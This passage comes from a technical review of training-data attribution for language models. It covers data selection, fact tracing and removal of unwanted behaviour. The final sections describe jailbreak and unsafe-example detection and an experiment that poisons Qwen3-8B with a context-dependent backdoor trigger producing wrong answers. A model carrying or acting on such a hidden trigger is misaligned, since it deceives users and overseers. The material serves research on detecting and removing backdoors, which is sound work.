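| Gradient similarity | 58.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 |
| LESS | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 |

LESS and gradient similarity scored below the random average on all three tasks, despite using about 11 times the compute. RDS+ scored highest on MMLU and BBH. LESS used gradients from a single checkpoint here, whereas Xia and colleagues combined several, so this does not test the full original method.

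Three random runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. If every method varies as much as random selection does, a score must differ from the random average by about 3.7 points on MMLU, 2.5 on GSM8K and 2.9 on BBH to be significant in a t-test at the 5% level. Only BM25's shortfall on BBH is that large. The table therefore provides no evidence that gradient-based selection helped, and it doesn't establish that RDS+ is better than random selection or that LESS is worse.

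Other experiments confirm that random baselines can vary this much. *LESSER* (Zhang, Wong and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of an earlier study with newly drawn random subsets, and one random baseline changed by 3.0 points even after averaging three runs. Retraining on the examples that LESS had originally selected reproduced the earlier results to within 0.9 points. Changing only the training seed on a fixed subset therefore misses much of the variation in a random baseline.

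### Lower loss without better answers

*A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* tests the scores more directly by checking whether they predict the loss of models trained on different parts of the pool. It uses about 198,000 instruction examples and five target tasks: GSM8K, BBH, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), TyDiQA (questions in several languages) and Codex (Python programming). It compares LESS gradients with RDS+ and an off-the-shelf sentence encoder.

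For each task and representation, they ordered the pool by round-robin selection and divided the list into ten bands, from nearest to the queries to farthest. They then trained Llama 2 7B on the first 500 examples from each band. If the distances carry information about training effects, query loss should rise from the first band to the tenth.

With LESS, query loss rose consistently with distance, and the nearest band gave the lowest loss on every task. With RDS+ and the sentence encoder, distance had little relation to query loss, and the farthest band sometimes gave the lowest loss. Zhang and colleagues measured this contrast using four models and the same five tasks. The average rank correlation between band and query loss was 0.89 for LESS and 0.06 for RDS+.

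This is evidence that LESS scores predict something about retraining, because a new model was trained on each band and the scores had ranked the models' losses in advance. But it only compares groups of 500 examples from widely separated parts of the ranking, so it doesn't show that LESS can order individual examples within a band.

In the nearest band, the sentence encoder gave better task performance than LESS on four of the five tasks, even though its query loss was much higher. Across all ten bands, LESS distance still correlated strongly with task performance on four tasks, so the scores separated useful regions of the pool from useless ones but did not identify the region that gave the best task performance.

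A model can have lower query loss than another model and still be less accurate. Query loss depends on the probability of every token in a reference response, including its wording and layout, while accuracy usually depends on the final answer. Suppose a reference response has 20 tokens, one of which is the answer. Model A gives each of the 19 other tokens a probability of 0.9, but gives the right answer 0.4 and a wrong one 0.5. Model B gives each of the other tokens 0.6 and the right answer 0.9. The average loss is 0.15 for model A and 0.49 for model B, but if each model chooses its most probable answer, only model B answers correctly.

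LESS uses the loss as its behavior surrogate, so its scores predict loss. Training on the data it selects can teach a model the style of the reference responses and lower the loss without making more answers right. A low benchmark score therefore does not show that LESS mispredicted the loss. A high benchmark score for RDS+ is not evidence that its distances predict loss either, since the distance bands show that they mostly don't.

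The experimenters also divided the nearest band into ten smaller bands. LESS distance still tracked query loss across these bands, but the resulting models performed about equally well on the tasks. Predicting loss more accurately therefore made little difference to benchmark performance within the region that a selection method would choose from.

### Budgets, pools and borrowed scores

In a second set of experiments, *A Critical Look* varied the budget from 500 to 10,000 examples, using round-robin selection throughout. LESS had the lowest query loss on all five tasks, while RDS+ and the sentence encoder sometimes had a higher loss than random selection. Task performance was less consistent. Zhang and colleagues compiled the following results for Llama 2 7B. They reran MMLU-Pro and took the other results from the earlier runs. Each figure is an average of three runs.

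| Task | LESS, 1,000 | RDS+, 1,000 | Random, 1,000 | LESS, 10,000 | RDS+, 10,000 | Random, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TyDiQA | 54.6 | 46.2 | 49.4 | 53.6 | 50.7 | 52.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 19.2 | 19.6 | 16.3 | 21.0 | 20.7 | 20.7 |
| GSM8K | 19.2 | 22.2 | 15.0 | 22.6 | 24.2 | 17.3 |
| Codex | 25.0 | 27.7 | 26.4 | 26.6 | 29.7 | 30.6 |
| BBH | 40.5 | 40.3 | 39.1 | 43.1 | 42.7 | 41.5 |

On TyDiQA and MMLU-Pro, LESS lost most of its advantage over random selection as the budget grew. *A Critical Look* gives a theoretical reason to expect this: a larger random sample resembles the pool more closely, which lowers the upper limit on what selection can gain. But LESS's advantage did not shrink on GSM8K and BBH, and on Codex LESS did worse than random selection at both budgets.

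The best evidence for LESS as a selector comes from TyDiQA. Zhang and colleagues report results for four models at three budgets, and LESS beat random selection on TyDiQA in all 12 comparisons. RDS+ lost to random selection in 10 of them. But on Codex, LESS had a lower average than random selection in nine of 12 comparisons. An experimenter who tested only one of these tasks could conclude that LESS is better or worse than random selection, depending on the task.

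LESS lost much of its advantage on the benchmarks when *A Critical Look* replaced the original pool with Dolci Instruct, a newer collection, although LESS distances still tracked query loss closely. RDS+ and the sentence encoder now often matched or beat LESS on BBH, Codex and GSM8K, while LESS kept its lead on TyDiQA. No selection rule was consistently best with the new pool.

Sometimes the right baseline is the model before fine-tuning. On MMLU-Pro, the original Qwen3 4B model did better than the versions fine-tuned on selected data. A method that beats random selection in such a case may only have chosen data that did less damage.

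Attribution scores can help select useful data even when they are computed from a different model than the one being trained. In another experiment in *A Critical Look*, LESS used gradients from models with 135 million parameters to select data for Llama 2 7B. These selections matched or beat random ones on every task, and sometimes beat those based on Llama 2's own gradients. Selections based on another small model, Pythia-160M, did no better than random ones on several tasks. The successes don't establish how well a small model's gradients predict the effects of training a larger one.

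These comparisons also leave out most of the compute involved. For Llama 2 7B, computing LESS gradients takes between 97% and 99.7% of the combined compute for scoring and training, according to Zhang and colleagues. By their formulas, scoring the whole pool takes about 1.6 times as much compute as training on all of it for two epochs, or complete passes. A developer can reuse the gradients for other targets, which spreads that compute across them. None of the comparisons above meets the equal-compute standard of Matlin and colleagues, which would let the baselines use the difference to train on more data.

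### Length and answer format

Budgets usually count examples, so a method that chooses longer texts gets more training data. *A Critical Look* found that LESS chose shorter texts than RDS+ and the sentence encoder for every task. It suggests that this difference in length may help explain why the other two stay competitive at larger budgets.

Length alone can be a strong selection signal. *DeGMatch* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) selected 10,000 of about 93,000 worked solutions to math problems, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on them, and averaged performance over eight math tests.

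| Selection method | Training tokens per epoch (millions) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 60.3 | 55.03 |
| LESS | 70.6 | 56.98 |
| RDS+ | 85.2 | 58.19 |
| Longest solutions | 142.3 | 58.73 |
| DeGMatch | 86.9 | 60.73 |

Choosing the longest solutions, without using any information about the target, beat both LESS and RDS+. Across all ten methods that selected 10,000 solutions, the Spearman correlation between the number of training tokens and the average score is 0.85. Part of a scoring method's apparent advantage may therefore come from training on more text.

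Length explains only part of the results. DeGMatch, the paper's own method, scored highest with far fewer tokens than the longest solutions. When Lee and colleagues selected programming examples, the longest ones did worse than random examples on both tests.

The benchmark can also introduce error if scores depend on answer format. Zhang and colleagues found that many fine-tuned models failed to give MMLU-Pro answers in the expected format when the prompt contained no examples, so accuracy depended mainly on format. When they reran the test with five examples in the prompt, the four selection methods they compared scored within 1.3 points of one another for every model at budgets of 5,000 and 10,000. A gain on the version without examples could mean only that the selected data had taught the model how to format its answers.

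A random baseline can also score unusually low, which makes a selector look much better than it is. With OLMo3-7B on GSM8K, random selection scored 61.5 with 1,000 examples, 28.7 with 5,000 and 70.0 with 10,000. The standard deviation at 5,000 was 12.1 points. LESS scored 73.0 with 5,000 examples, an apparent gain of 44 points over random selection. Random data is unlikely to be so much worse at 5,000 examples than at 1,000 or 10,000, and the low score may have another cause, such as answer format. This one result accounts for 2.2 points of LESS's 3.1-point average lead over random selection across all models and tasks at 5,000 examples.

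### Why gradient selection can work

If LESS lowers query loss reliably, one might expect its success to depend on finding particular influential examples. Zhang and colleagues tested this with LESSER, a cheaper selector that uses only the gradient of the model's output layer. For a response with tokens $y_t$, this gradient is

$$g=\sum_t (p_t-e_{y_t})\,h_t^\top,$$

where $p_t$ is the vector of predicted probabilities, $e_{y_t}$ has a 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere, and $h_t$ is the final internal activation. The dot product of two such gradients adds up, over all pairs of tokens, the similarity of the activations times the similarity of the prediction errors. It is therefore a form of representation similarity with the training and behavior signals restored. Computing it needs no backward pass through the model, which cuts the compute for scoring by a factor of 9.7.

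LESSER and LESS had similar benchmark results but chose very different data. Their scores had an average absolute difference of 1.3 points across 60 combinations of model, task and budget. For Llama 2 7B, their selections of 5,000 examples had between 214 and 505 examples in common, depending on the task, compared with about 127 expected for two random selections. In a separate comparison using the models before fine-tuning, rankings of individual examples based on output-layer gradients and full gradients had a median correlation of only 0.52.

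To explain this, Zhang and colleagues compared the gradients of whole training batches. Pairs of random 128-example batches had gradients with a median cosine similarity of 0.81, so most of the direction of a training step was common to the pool, regardless of which examples were selected.

A simple calculation shows how batches can agree so closely when single examples do not. Write each example's gradient as $\mu+d_i$, where $\mu$ is the average over the pool and the deviations $d_i$ average to zero, with mean squared length $\sigma^2$. Averaging $B$ random examples leaves $\mu$ unchanged but reduces the mean squared length of the deviation to $\sigma^2/B$. The cosine between two random batches is then roughly

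$$\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2+\sigma^2/B}.$$

If this equals 0.81 when $B=128$, then $\sigma^2$ is about 30 times $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$. Two single examples would then typically have a cosine of about 0.03.

Zhang and colleagues subtracted the average gradient of a random batch to isolate the part of the direction that selection contributes. Two separate batches from the same LESS selection then had a median alignment of 0.53. The alignment of LESS batches was 0.29 with LESSER batches, 0.03 with RDS+ batches and about zero with random ones. LESS and LESSER therefore push the model in related directions through mostly different examples. Both methods also reached more than 80% of their greatest reduction in query loss within the first 10 of 80 training steps, compared with 35% for random selection.

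Gradient-based selection can succeed if the errors in individual scores largely cancel when the optimizer averages a batch. Zhang and colleagues suggest that close agreement with full gradients may be the wrong goal for a selector, even if attribution requires it. A developer who wants to know whether one particular document caused a behavior has no batch over which to average the errors.

Alignment with LESS isn't necessary for good benchmark results, either. At the budget of 5,000 used for these comparisons, average scores across the four models and five tasks were 54.3 for RDS+, 54.1 for LESS and 53.9 for LESSER. RDS+ did as well as the gradient methods even though it pushed the model in a direction almost unrelated to theirs.

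Lee and colleagues found a related problem in their math solutions. Even after they subtracted the average gradient, 50 directions accounted for 87% to 89% of the remaining variation between gradients. These directions were similar whichever math test was the target, so changing the query set had little effect on the ranking. They then tried to identify which of five targets had produced a ranking, where chance accuracy would be 20%. They were correct 56% of the time using only the 50 dominant directions, and 71% of the time after removing those directions and the average.

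DeGMatch uses this finding. It first keeps the candidates whose problem statements resemble the target problems, then removes the shared directions from their gradients before comparing them with the target gradients. In a smaller experiment with 3,000 solutions and four tests, random selection averaged 41.4, and selecting by problem-statement similarity alone averaged 43.6. Adding ordinary gradient matching raised the score to 44.9, and removing the shared directions raised it to 45.9. The full method, which also accounts for gradient size, reached 46.5.

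Removing shared directions improves results modestly and unevenly. On the 2024 AIME, one of the four tests, it lowered the score from 36.9 to 34.6. Ranking by similarity of the problem statements, without gradients, accounted for 2.2 points of the full method's 5.2-point gain over random selection.

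## Fact tracing: text that states a fact and text that taught it

Unlike data selection, fact tracing has a list of right answers prepared in advance. If a language model answers that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, an experimenter can collect the training passages that state this and check how high an attribution method ranks them.

The text "behind" a fact can be a passage that states the fact, which a reader could cite as evidence, or a passage that taught it, meaning that its presence in the training data raises the model's probability of producing the fact. A passage can do either without the other. If the training data already states a fact a thousand times, one more clear statement may barely change that probability. A passage that keeps mentioning Warsaw alongside other Polish cities may make "Warsaw" a more likely answer to a question about Poland's capital without ever calling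 it the capital.

The usual metrics measure only whether a method finds passages that state the fact. Recall measures how often such passages appear near the top of the ranking. Mean reciprocal rank is the average, over all queries, of one divided by the position of the first such passage, so a query scores 0.25 if that passage comes fourth. Neither metric requires retraining, and whether a passage states a fact doesn't depend on the model.

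### A benchmark that word matching won

In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) proposed the fact-tracing task and built its first benchmark, FTRACE. They took sentences from Wikipedia abstracts annotated with the facts they express, hid one entity in each, and fine-tuned the language model mT5 to fill the gap. They tested attribution methods on facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterward. They reasoned that, with a few caveats, the model must have learned these facts from the fine-tuning sentences that state them.

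Scoring all 1.56 million training examples would have taken too much compute, so the attribution methods ranked only a small candidate set for each query. Each set contained every sentence that states the fact, BM25's top 100 results, 100 random examples with the same answer and 100 other random examples. Leaving out most of the wrong candidates can only raise a method's reciprocal rank. BM25 still scored highest, at 0.776, compared with 0.643 for similarity of internal activations and 0.486 for TracIn.

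TracIn did better, at 0.624, with checkpoints from before fine-tuning, when the model still got these facts wrong. Akyürek and colleagues suspected that saturation was part of the problem, because the gradients on a fact the model already fits are close to zero, as with memorized labels. They also suspected that BM25 benefited from wording shared between the queries and the sentences.

They therefore built a second dataset from invented entities, each written in four ways (such as "4-entity" and "entity-IV"), and paraphrased the relations between them. TracIn now ranked a correct example first for every query, while BM25's reciprocal rank was 0.877. TracIn's top ten results were 99.5% correct, compared with 52% for BM25. This reversed the earlier order of the methods, although TracIn again ranked only a small candidate set.

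An attribution method can score well on a small candidate set and still fail on a full collection. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, tested TRAK with about 300 wrong candidates per query and got a reciprocal rank of 0.401. When they used all 19.6 million sentences in their collection as candidates, the figure fell to 0.001. Collection size alone can cause such a drop. If a method ranks the right sentence above 99% of the wrong ones, that sentence comes about fourth among 300 candidates but about 196,000th among 19.6 million.

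### TrackStar and the tail-patch step

Chang and colleagues tested separately how well attribution methods find text that states a fact and text that taught the fact to the model. They trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of 365 million web passages, and chose 5,415 facts as queries. Each method first searched 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia abstracts. On average, 2.5 of these sentences stated each fact.

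Their own method, TrackStar, processes the training gradient and the query gradient in the same way and takes the dot product of the results:

$$\text{score}(z,q)=\frac{G(z)}{\lVert G(z)\rVert}\cdot\frac{G(q)}{\lVert G(q)\rVert},\qquad G(z)=R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla_\theta L(z)}{\sqrt V}.$$

Dividing by $\sqrt V$ normalizes each component of the gradient by its typical size. The random projection $P$ then compresses the result to 65,536 numbers. The matrix $R$ approximates the Hessian. Because $R$ includes gradients from the queries as well as the training data, it reduces the weight of directions that all the queries share, such as those produced by the prompt's wording.

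To test whether a passage moves the model, Chang and colleagues introduced the tail-patch score. Start from the finished model, with parameters $\theta$, and take one training step on the passage ranked $i$ to get $\theta_i$. Then measure the change in the probability of the answer $y$ after the prompt $u$, and average over the top ten passages:

$$\text{tail-patch}=\frac1{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\big[p_{\theta_i}(y\mid u)-p_{\theta}(y\mid u)\big].$$

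The table shows averages over all queries. Recall is the share of facts stated in at least one of the top ten sentences, and tail-patch scores are in percentage points.

| Ranking | Reciprocal rank | Recall in top ten | Tail-patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences labeled as stating the fact | – | – | +0.52 |
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.773 | +0.41 |
| Gecko (text embeddings) | 0.620 | 0.794 | +0.31 |
| TRAK | 0.001 | 0.001 | −0.02 |
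| Gradient dot product | 0.064 | 0.114 | +0.35 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.266 | 0.358 | +0.65 |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.496 | +0.90 |

BM25 was much better at finding sentences that state the fact, but the sentences TrackStar retrieved raised the answer's probability more than twice as much. They also raised it more than the sentences labeled as correct did, so a method that retrieved only labeled sentences would have had a perfect retrieval score but a lower tail-patch score than TrackStar.

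Among gradient methods, however, the two measures mostly agree. Across TrackStar and the five simpler versions that Chang and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between reciprocal rank and tail-patch score is 0.83. Retrieval scores can therefore help a developer choose between two gradient methods, even though they give the wrong order when comparing a gradient method with BM25.

Chang and colleagues repeated the search over all of C4 because the Wikipedia sentences were not the model's training set. BM25 found a passage stating the fact for 84.5% of queries, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar. The tail-patch score was +0.83 for BM25 and +2.11 for TrackStar.

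A tail-patch score measures how one more training step on a passage would change a finished model. It does not measure how the model would differ if it had never been trained on the passage, and a passage that taught the fact early in training may have no further effect. The test also favors gradient methods, because they estimate the effect of a very similar step.

### Influential passages that do not state the fact

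For facts that occur between 100 and 1,000 times in C4, close to 40% of TrackStar's top ten passages stated the fact, and another 40% matched at least part of one entity's name. Overall, 62% at least partly matched the answer. Chang and colleagues suggest that such passages make the model more likely to give that answer, whatever the question.

Some passages supply a step in an inference. For a question about the native language of the Dutch writer Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema, the top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam. Other passages appear to be noise, such as a podcast listing that ranked first for a question about the city where Cadillac was founded. A low retrieval score can therefore come from either useful indirect evidence or error.

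TrackStar's retrieval scores rose as models grew from 154 million to 8 billion parameters and as each model trained on more text. Chang and colleagues conclude that the text that influences a model and the text that supports a fact overlap more as models improve, because more capable models rely more on text that states the facts. The scores could also have risen because gradients from better models are easier to search. Even in the largest model, the labeled sentences still had less effect than the text TrackStar chose.

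### Breaking the overlap in wording

The fact-tracing task in DATE-LM removes BM25's main advantage by altering entities. Jiao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 5,473 short factual examples, some of which consistently gave a wrong answer. For example, they replaced Italy with Canada in half the examples about a chosen entity. The models then gave some of these wrong answers to new questions, and each attribution method had to find the altered examples responsible.

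One model output the claim that Pietro Ferrero died in Canada. A relevant training example contained the claim that the cheese caciocavallo was created in Canada. The correct examples in this task teach a substitution and need not state the claim in the query. This makes the task closer to finding what taught the model, but different from finding evidence for a fact.

Jiao and colleagues then deleted the ten highest-ranked examples for each entity, retrained, and measured how often the models still gave the planted wrong answers. The original models had consistently given those answers on these queries.

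| Method | Pythia-1B: recall in top 50 | Pythia-1B: wrong answers after removal | Llama 3.1 8B: recall in top 50 | Llama 3.1 8B: wrong answers after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.305 | 17.9% | 0.313 | 27.3% |
| Representation similarity | 0.376 | 13.3% | 0.625 | 20.2% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.466 | 17.0% | 0.226 | 32.5% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.493 | 12.7% | 0.626 | 1.0% |
| LESS | 0.500 | 12.4% | 0.491 | 23.0% |

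Every attribution method had higher recall than BM25, except the gradient dot product on the 8B model. But representation similarity almost tied with the gradient cosine there, so the result doesn't show that the task requires estimating training effects. The two methods' removal results were far apart, at 20.2% and 1.0%, so methods that find the same share of the labeled examples can still differ greatly in how much their top ten matter.

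On the 8B model, the five methods rank in the same order by recall as by the effect of removal. On the two smaller models, which were tested with seven methods, the rank correlation between the two orders is 0.72 for Pythia-1B and 0.58 for Llama 3.2 1B. Recall on this task is therefore some evidence about the effect of retraining without the chosen examples. But the comparison lacks a model retrained after random deletions, so it is hard to tell how much of each fall came from removing those examples and how much from training again.

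On the older FTRACE data, recall was a misleading measure of which examples mattered to the model. With Llama 3.1 8B, BM25 found 86.6% of the supporting examples in its top 50 and LESS found 3.6%. But when Jiao and colleagues removed each method's top ten examples and retrained, accuracy was lower for LESS (29.3%) than for BM25 (39.3%), which means LESS had chosen the examples that mattered more.

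### Retraining first to find where a fact was learned

In all these tasks, the experimenter decides which examples count as right answers. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked that decision by retraining before they tested any attribution method. They trained one model on all the data and another on the same data without the sentences that contain a target property. They kept only the queries that the first model got right and the second got wrong, which gave them evidence that the removed sentences mattered for those queries.

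The properties were four grammatical patterns and a set of facts about pairs of entities. The models resembled GPT-2 and were trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. To focus on the property, the main ranking scored each sentence by its influence on the correct version of the query minus its influence on an incorrect version. The table gives results for the largest models, with the precision of the best influence method.

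| Target property | Accuracy with all data | Accuracy without target sentences | Best precision in top ten | BM25 by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier ("There are few cars") | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% | Lower |
| Word order in questions ("Which girls ran?") | 58.7% | 44.5% | At most 51% | About equal |
| Words that need a negative ("not … anymore") | 86.0% | 54.0% | At most 51% | Lower |
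| Reflexive pronouns ("The boy hurt himself") | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, mixed public-domain and openly licensed text | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% | Lower |

Influence methods recovered the target sentences best for the pattern whose deletion reduced accuracy least. Among the grammatical patterns, they did worst on reflexive pronouns, even though deleting those sentences lowered accuracy by 25 points. BM25 recovered the reflexive pronoun sentences perfectly, probably because the correct and incorrect versions differ only in the pronoun, so it only had to match that word.

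The same subtraction made BM25 worse at tracing facts. If the two versions are "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", the word "Paris" cancels out and BM25 searches for "France" alone. BM25 improved substantially when Sindlinger and colleagues ranked by the correct version only, so it lost on facts partly because of the ranking rule.

The retraining step also showed how hard it is to say where a model learned a fact. Sindlinger and colleagues deleted every sentence they could find that mentioned both entities, and for less common entities also the sentences that mentioned only one. The model trained on Wikipedia had known about 660 of the tested facts, and only 261 of these disappeared, even though nearly all the text that could have stated them was gone. Some of the surviving facts may be lucky guesses, or the search may have missed unusual names. Some of the losses may also be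 ordinary variation between training runs, because each model was trained only once.

For the facts that did disappear, a precision of 26% is far above chance, since the methods searched about 5 million sentences. But only 19% of the top ten sentences chosen by K-FAC, a simpler relative of EK-FAC, mentioned both entities, while 66% mentioned just one. A sentence counted as correct only if it mentioned both, although the retraining test had sometimes deleted sentences that mentioned one. Some of the apparent errors may therefore have helped teach the fact.

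### Repetition, distractors and diluted scores

Real training data repeats facts in many forms and contains many passages that merely resemble the query. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied these conditions one at a time. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on documents about invented functions, each of which returns a fixed invented token, and tested whether each method could find the documents that describe a queried function.

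With 50 functions and one document for each, TRAK's recall was 0.88 and EK-FAC's was 0.70. With 50 documents for each, TRAK's recall fell to 0.07 and EK-FAC's to 0.45. Adding distractors, which copied the wording of the queries but described other functions, reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero. BM25's recall stayed close to 1 throughout because each function has a unique name.

The scores may have stayed just as accurate while recall fell, since a low score for each of 50 redundant documents could be a correct prediction. The experimenters also kept the number of training steps about constant, so the model trained on each document 200 times in the first condition and four times in the last.

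Yu and colleagues traced much of the fall to how methods combine a document's tokens. The documents are about 240 tokens long, and only a few tokens give the function's value. If ten tokens each contribute 1 to the score and the rest contribute nothing, the average is about 0.04, which noise from the other 230 can easily hide.

The usual training loss makes this worse. For a token that the model predicts with probability $p$, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, $-\ln p$, is

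$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{CE}}=(1-p)\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{odds}},\qquad L_{\text{odds}}=-\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A token with probability 0.99 keeps only 1% of its log-odds gradient, while a token with probability 0.2 keeps 80%. Once the model has learned a fact, it is likely to assign high probability to the token that expresses the fact, so that token's signal almost disappears.

The proposed fix uses the log-odds gradient and averages only the ten highest-scoring tokens. In one test with distractors and 50 documents per function, it raised the recall of the gradient dot product from 0.01 to 1.00. With only one of the two changes, recall reached 0.30 or 0.35. On a harder task, where the model had to learn rules for sorting objects, the fix raised EK-FAC's average recall from 0.19 to 0.55.

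To check whether this improvement extended beyond retrieval, Yu and colleagues returned to FTRACE. They chose 50 facts that a small version of mT5 had learned during fine-tuning and found 11,522 training examples that state them. They used each method to select the same number of examples to delete, retrained the model without them, and compared its accuracy on the 50 facts with that of models retrained on all the data.

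| Examples removed | Share of fact-stating examples removed | Drop on the 50 facts (points) | Drop on other facts with the same relations (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that state the facts | 100% | 9 | 1.1 |
| BM25 | 76% | 15 | 2.4 |
| TRAK, standard | 13% | 8 | 4.2 |
| TRAK, log-odds | 24% | 40 | 11.7 |
| EK-FAC, standard | 17% | 30 | 10.9 |
| EK-FAC, log-odds and top ten tokens | 28% | 46 | 13.9 |
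| Gradient dot product, standard | 8% | 7 | 3.1 |
| Gradient dot product, log-odds and top ten tokens | 18% | 23 | 7.7 |

The fix made every gradient method better at finding examples whose removal weakens the model's knowledge. Almost all of the gain came from the log-odds gradient, since keeping only the top ten tokens made little difference on this benchmark.

Deleting every example that states the facts caused a drop of only 9 points, which undermines the reasoning behind the benchmark's labels. A perfect retrieval method would have selected exactly those examples and done worse on the retraining test than standard EK-FAC, which found 17% of them. The estimates for the labeled examples and BM25 are less certain because they come from three retraining runs instead of eight, but the gap between them and the best methods is large.

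One likely explanation is that mT5 was trained on Wikipedia during its original training. It may have partly learned many of these facts then, and fine-tuning may have mainly taught it how to answer such questions. The last column of the table fits this explanation, because the deletions that most hurt performance on the 50 facts also hurt performance on other facts of the same kind. A search for the examples that taught the model that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw may therefore return examples that taught it how to answer questions about birthplaces.

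## Behavior removal: finding bad examples and changing the model

Researchers can report two kinds of success in behavior-removal experiments. One is detection, where an attribution method ranks examples already labeled as bad near the top. The other is a removal effect, where the behavior weakens after researchers delete the top-ranked examples and retrain the model.

Only the removal effect tests a prediction about retraining. Detection compares the scores with labels based on each example's content. As the fact-tracing experiments showed, the examples with the right content are not always the ones that affect the model most.

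A removal test covers only the part of the ranking that the experimenters delete. It also needs a comparison, because retraining on less data can change a model whichever examples are missing. Let $B$ be the rate of the unwanted behavior, $S$ the chosen examples and $R$ a random set of the same size. The quantity of interest is

$$B(\hat\theta_{-R})-B(\hat\theta_{-S}),$$

averaged over random sets and training runs. If it is positive, the chosen examples supported the behavior more than average examples did.

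### Unsafe examples and safe look-alikes

For the toxicity task in DATE-LM, Jiao and colleagues mixed between 66 and 97 unsafe examples into 10,000 harmless conversations. They did this three times, once each with unsafe examples from ToxicChat, XSTest-response and JailbreakBench. The queries were 10 or 30 other unsafe examples from the same dataset. A random ranking would have an average precision below 0.01.

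In a harder version, they added 66 to 121 safe look-alikes, such as a harmful request followed by a refusal. The table gives average precision over the three datasets, with Llama 3.1 8B as the model under study. WildGuard and Llama Guard are separate language models trained to recognize harmful text.

| Method | Without look-alikes | With look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | 0.989 | 0.585 |
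| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.371 | 0.234 |
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.782 | 0.766 |

Representation similarity was almost perfect until the look-alikes were added, while the classifiers' performance barely changed. A look-alike contains the same kind of request as an unsafe example but trains the model to give the opposite response, so deleting it would probably make the model less safe. A method that ranks it among the causes of unsafe behavior is therefore probably wrong about the effect of retraining without it, as well as about its label.

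Some of the highest detection scores probably came from recognizing a format. On JailbreakBench, gradient cosine had an average precision of 1.000 with the smaller model, Pythia-1B, but only 0.434 when the training set included look-alikes. Jiao and colleagues suggest that the dataset's regular structure made its examples easy to find. Even without the look-alikes, the score fell to 0.003, no better than chance, when they used the model's own unsafe replies as queries, although attribution is usually meant to explain what a model actually wrote. They attribute this drop to noisy gradients from those replies.

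### What changed after deleting 30 examples

Jiao and colleagues also deleted the top 30 examples chosen by each of four methods and retrained, using the version without look-alikes. GPT-4o rated the new models' replies from 1 to 5, and the attack success rate is the share that received a 5, the most harmful rating. The table compares their results for Llama 3.1 8B with the rates before filtering and after training on only the harmless conversations.

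| Training data | ToxicChat | XSTest-response | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 40.7% | 86.0% | 60.0% |
| No unsafe examples | 32.0% | 62.0% | 56.0% |
| Without representation similarity's top 30 | 29.3% | 80.0% | 74.0% |
| Without WildGuard's top 30 | 27.3% | 86.0% | 58.7% |
| Without LESS's top 30 | 22.7% | 72.0% | 55.3% |

Removing the examples LESS selected gave the lowest attack success rate on all three datasets, even though LESS was far worse than representation similarity at detecting unsafe examples. The same happened with the two smaller models, so LESS came first among the four methods in all nine comparisons. If the methods were equally good and the comparisons independent, the chance of this would be about 1 in 260,000. LESS probably did find examples that affected the model more.

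The size of the effect is much less certain. Deleting the 30 examples selected by LESS from the ToxicChat mixture appeared to make the model safer than deleting all 97 unsafe ones. Deleting the examples selected by representation similarity, nearly all of which were unsafe, appeared to raise the JailbreakBench rate by 14 points. With Pythia-1B, every filtered model did worse on JailbreakBench than the unfiltered one.

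These reversals suggest that results vary widely between training runs. Jiao and colleagues averaged over five sets of replies, which reduces the randomness in a model's answers but not in its training. The test sets also appear to be small. Every rate on XSTest-response is a multiple of two percentage points, as ten prompts answered five times each would produce. Without models retrained after random deletions for comparison, the results are better evidence for the ranking of the methods than for the size of any reduction.

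### A backdoor that needs a context

Planted backdoors give a clearer removal effect because the experimenters know what caused the behavior. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions, 500 of which were poisoned. Each poisoned question belonged to a "Review Set", carried a note that a "calibration protocol" was active, and had a wrong answer. Another 500 questions carried the same note but belonged to a "Practice Set" and had the right answer. The model learned to respond to the combination of the note and the Review Set, giving the planted wrong answer to 80.9% of new questions that had both. It stayed about 94% accurate on the two types of control question.

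Each method then chose 500 examples for deletion. The results are averages over three training seeds.

| Deleted examples | Share of poison deleted | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.5% | 80.9% |
| Representation similarity | 48.7% | 56.8% |
| LESS, response loss | 11.3% | 62.0% |
| TracIn, response loss | 50.3% | 56.3% |
| TracIn, answer margin | 74.7% | 5.1% |
| TracIn, answer logit | 84.3% | 5.3% |
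| All the poison | 100% | 5.0% |

TracIn worked as well as deleting all the poisoned data when it used a surrogate based only on the answer logit. With the usual response loss, it did no better than representation similarity. The choice of surrogate mattered because the poisoning changed only the answer, and the response loss also averages over the unchanged explanation.

Representation similarity partly succeeded because the poisoned examples share their markers with the queries, but it could not reliably distinguish the two kinds of marked question. The harmless marked questions made up 21% of its selection, about twice their share of the data, and deleting those questions alone leaves the backdoor intact. On Llama 3.1 8B, which learned a weaker backdoor, representation similarity was the best detector, with an average precision of 0.626 compared with 0.464 for TracIn with the answer logit.

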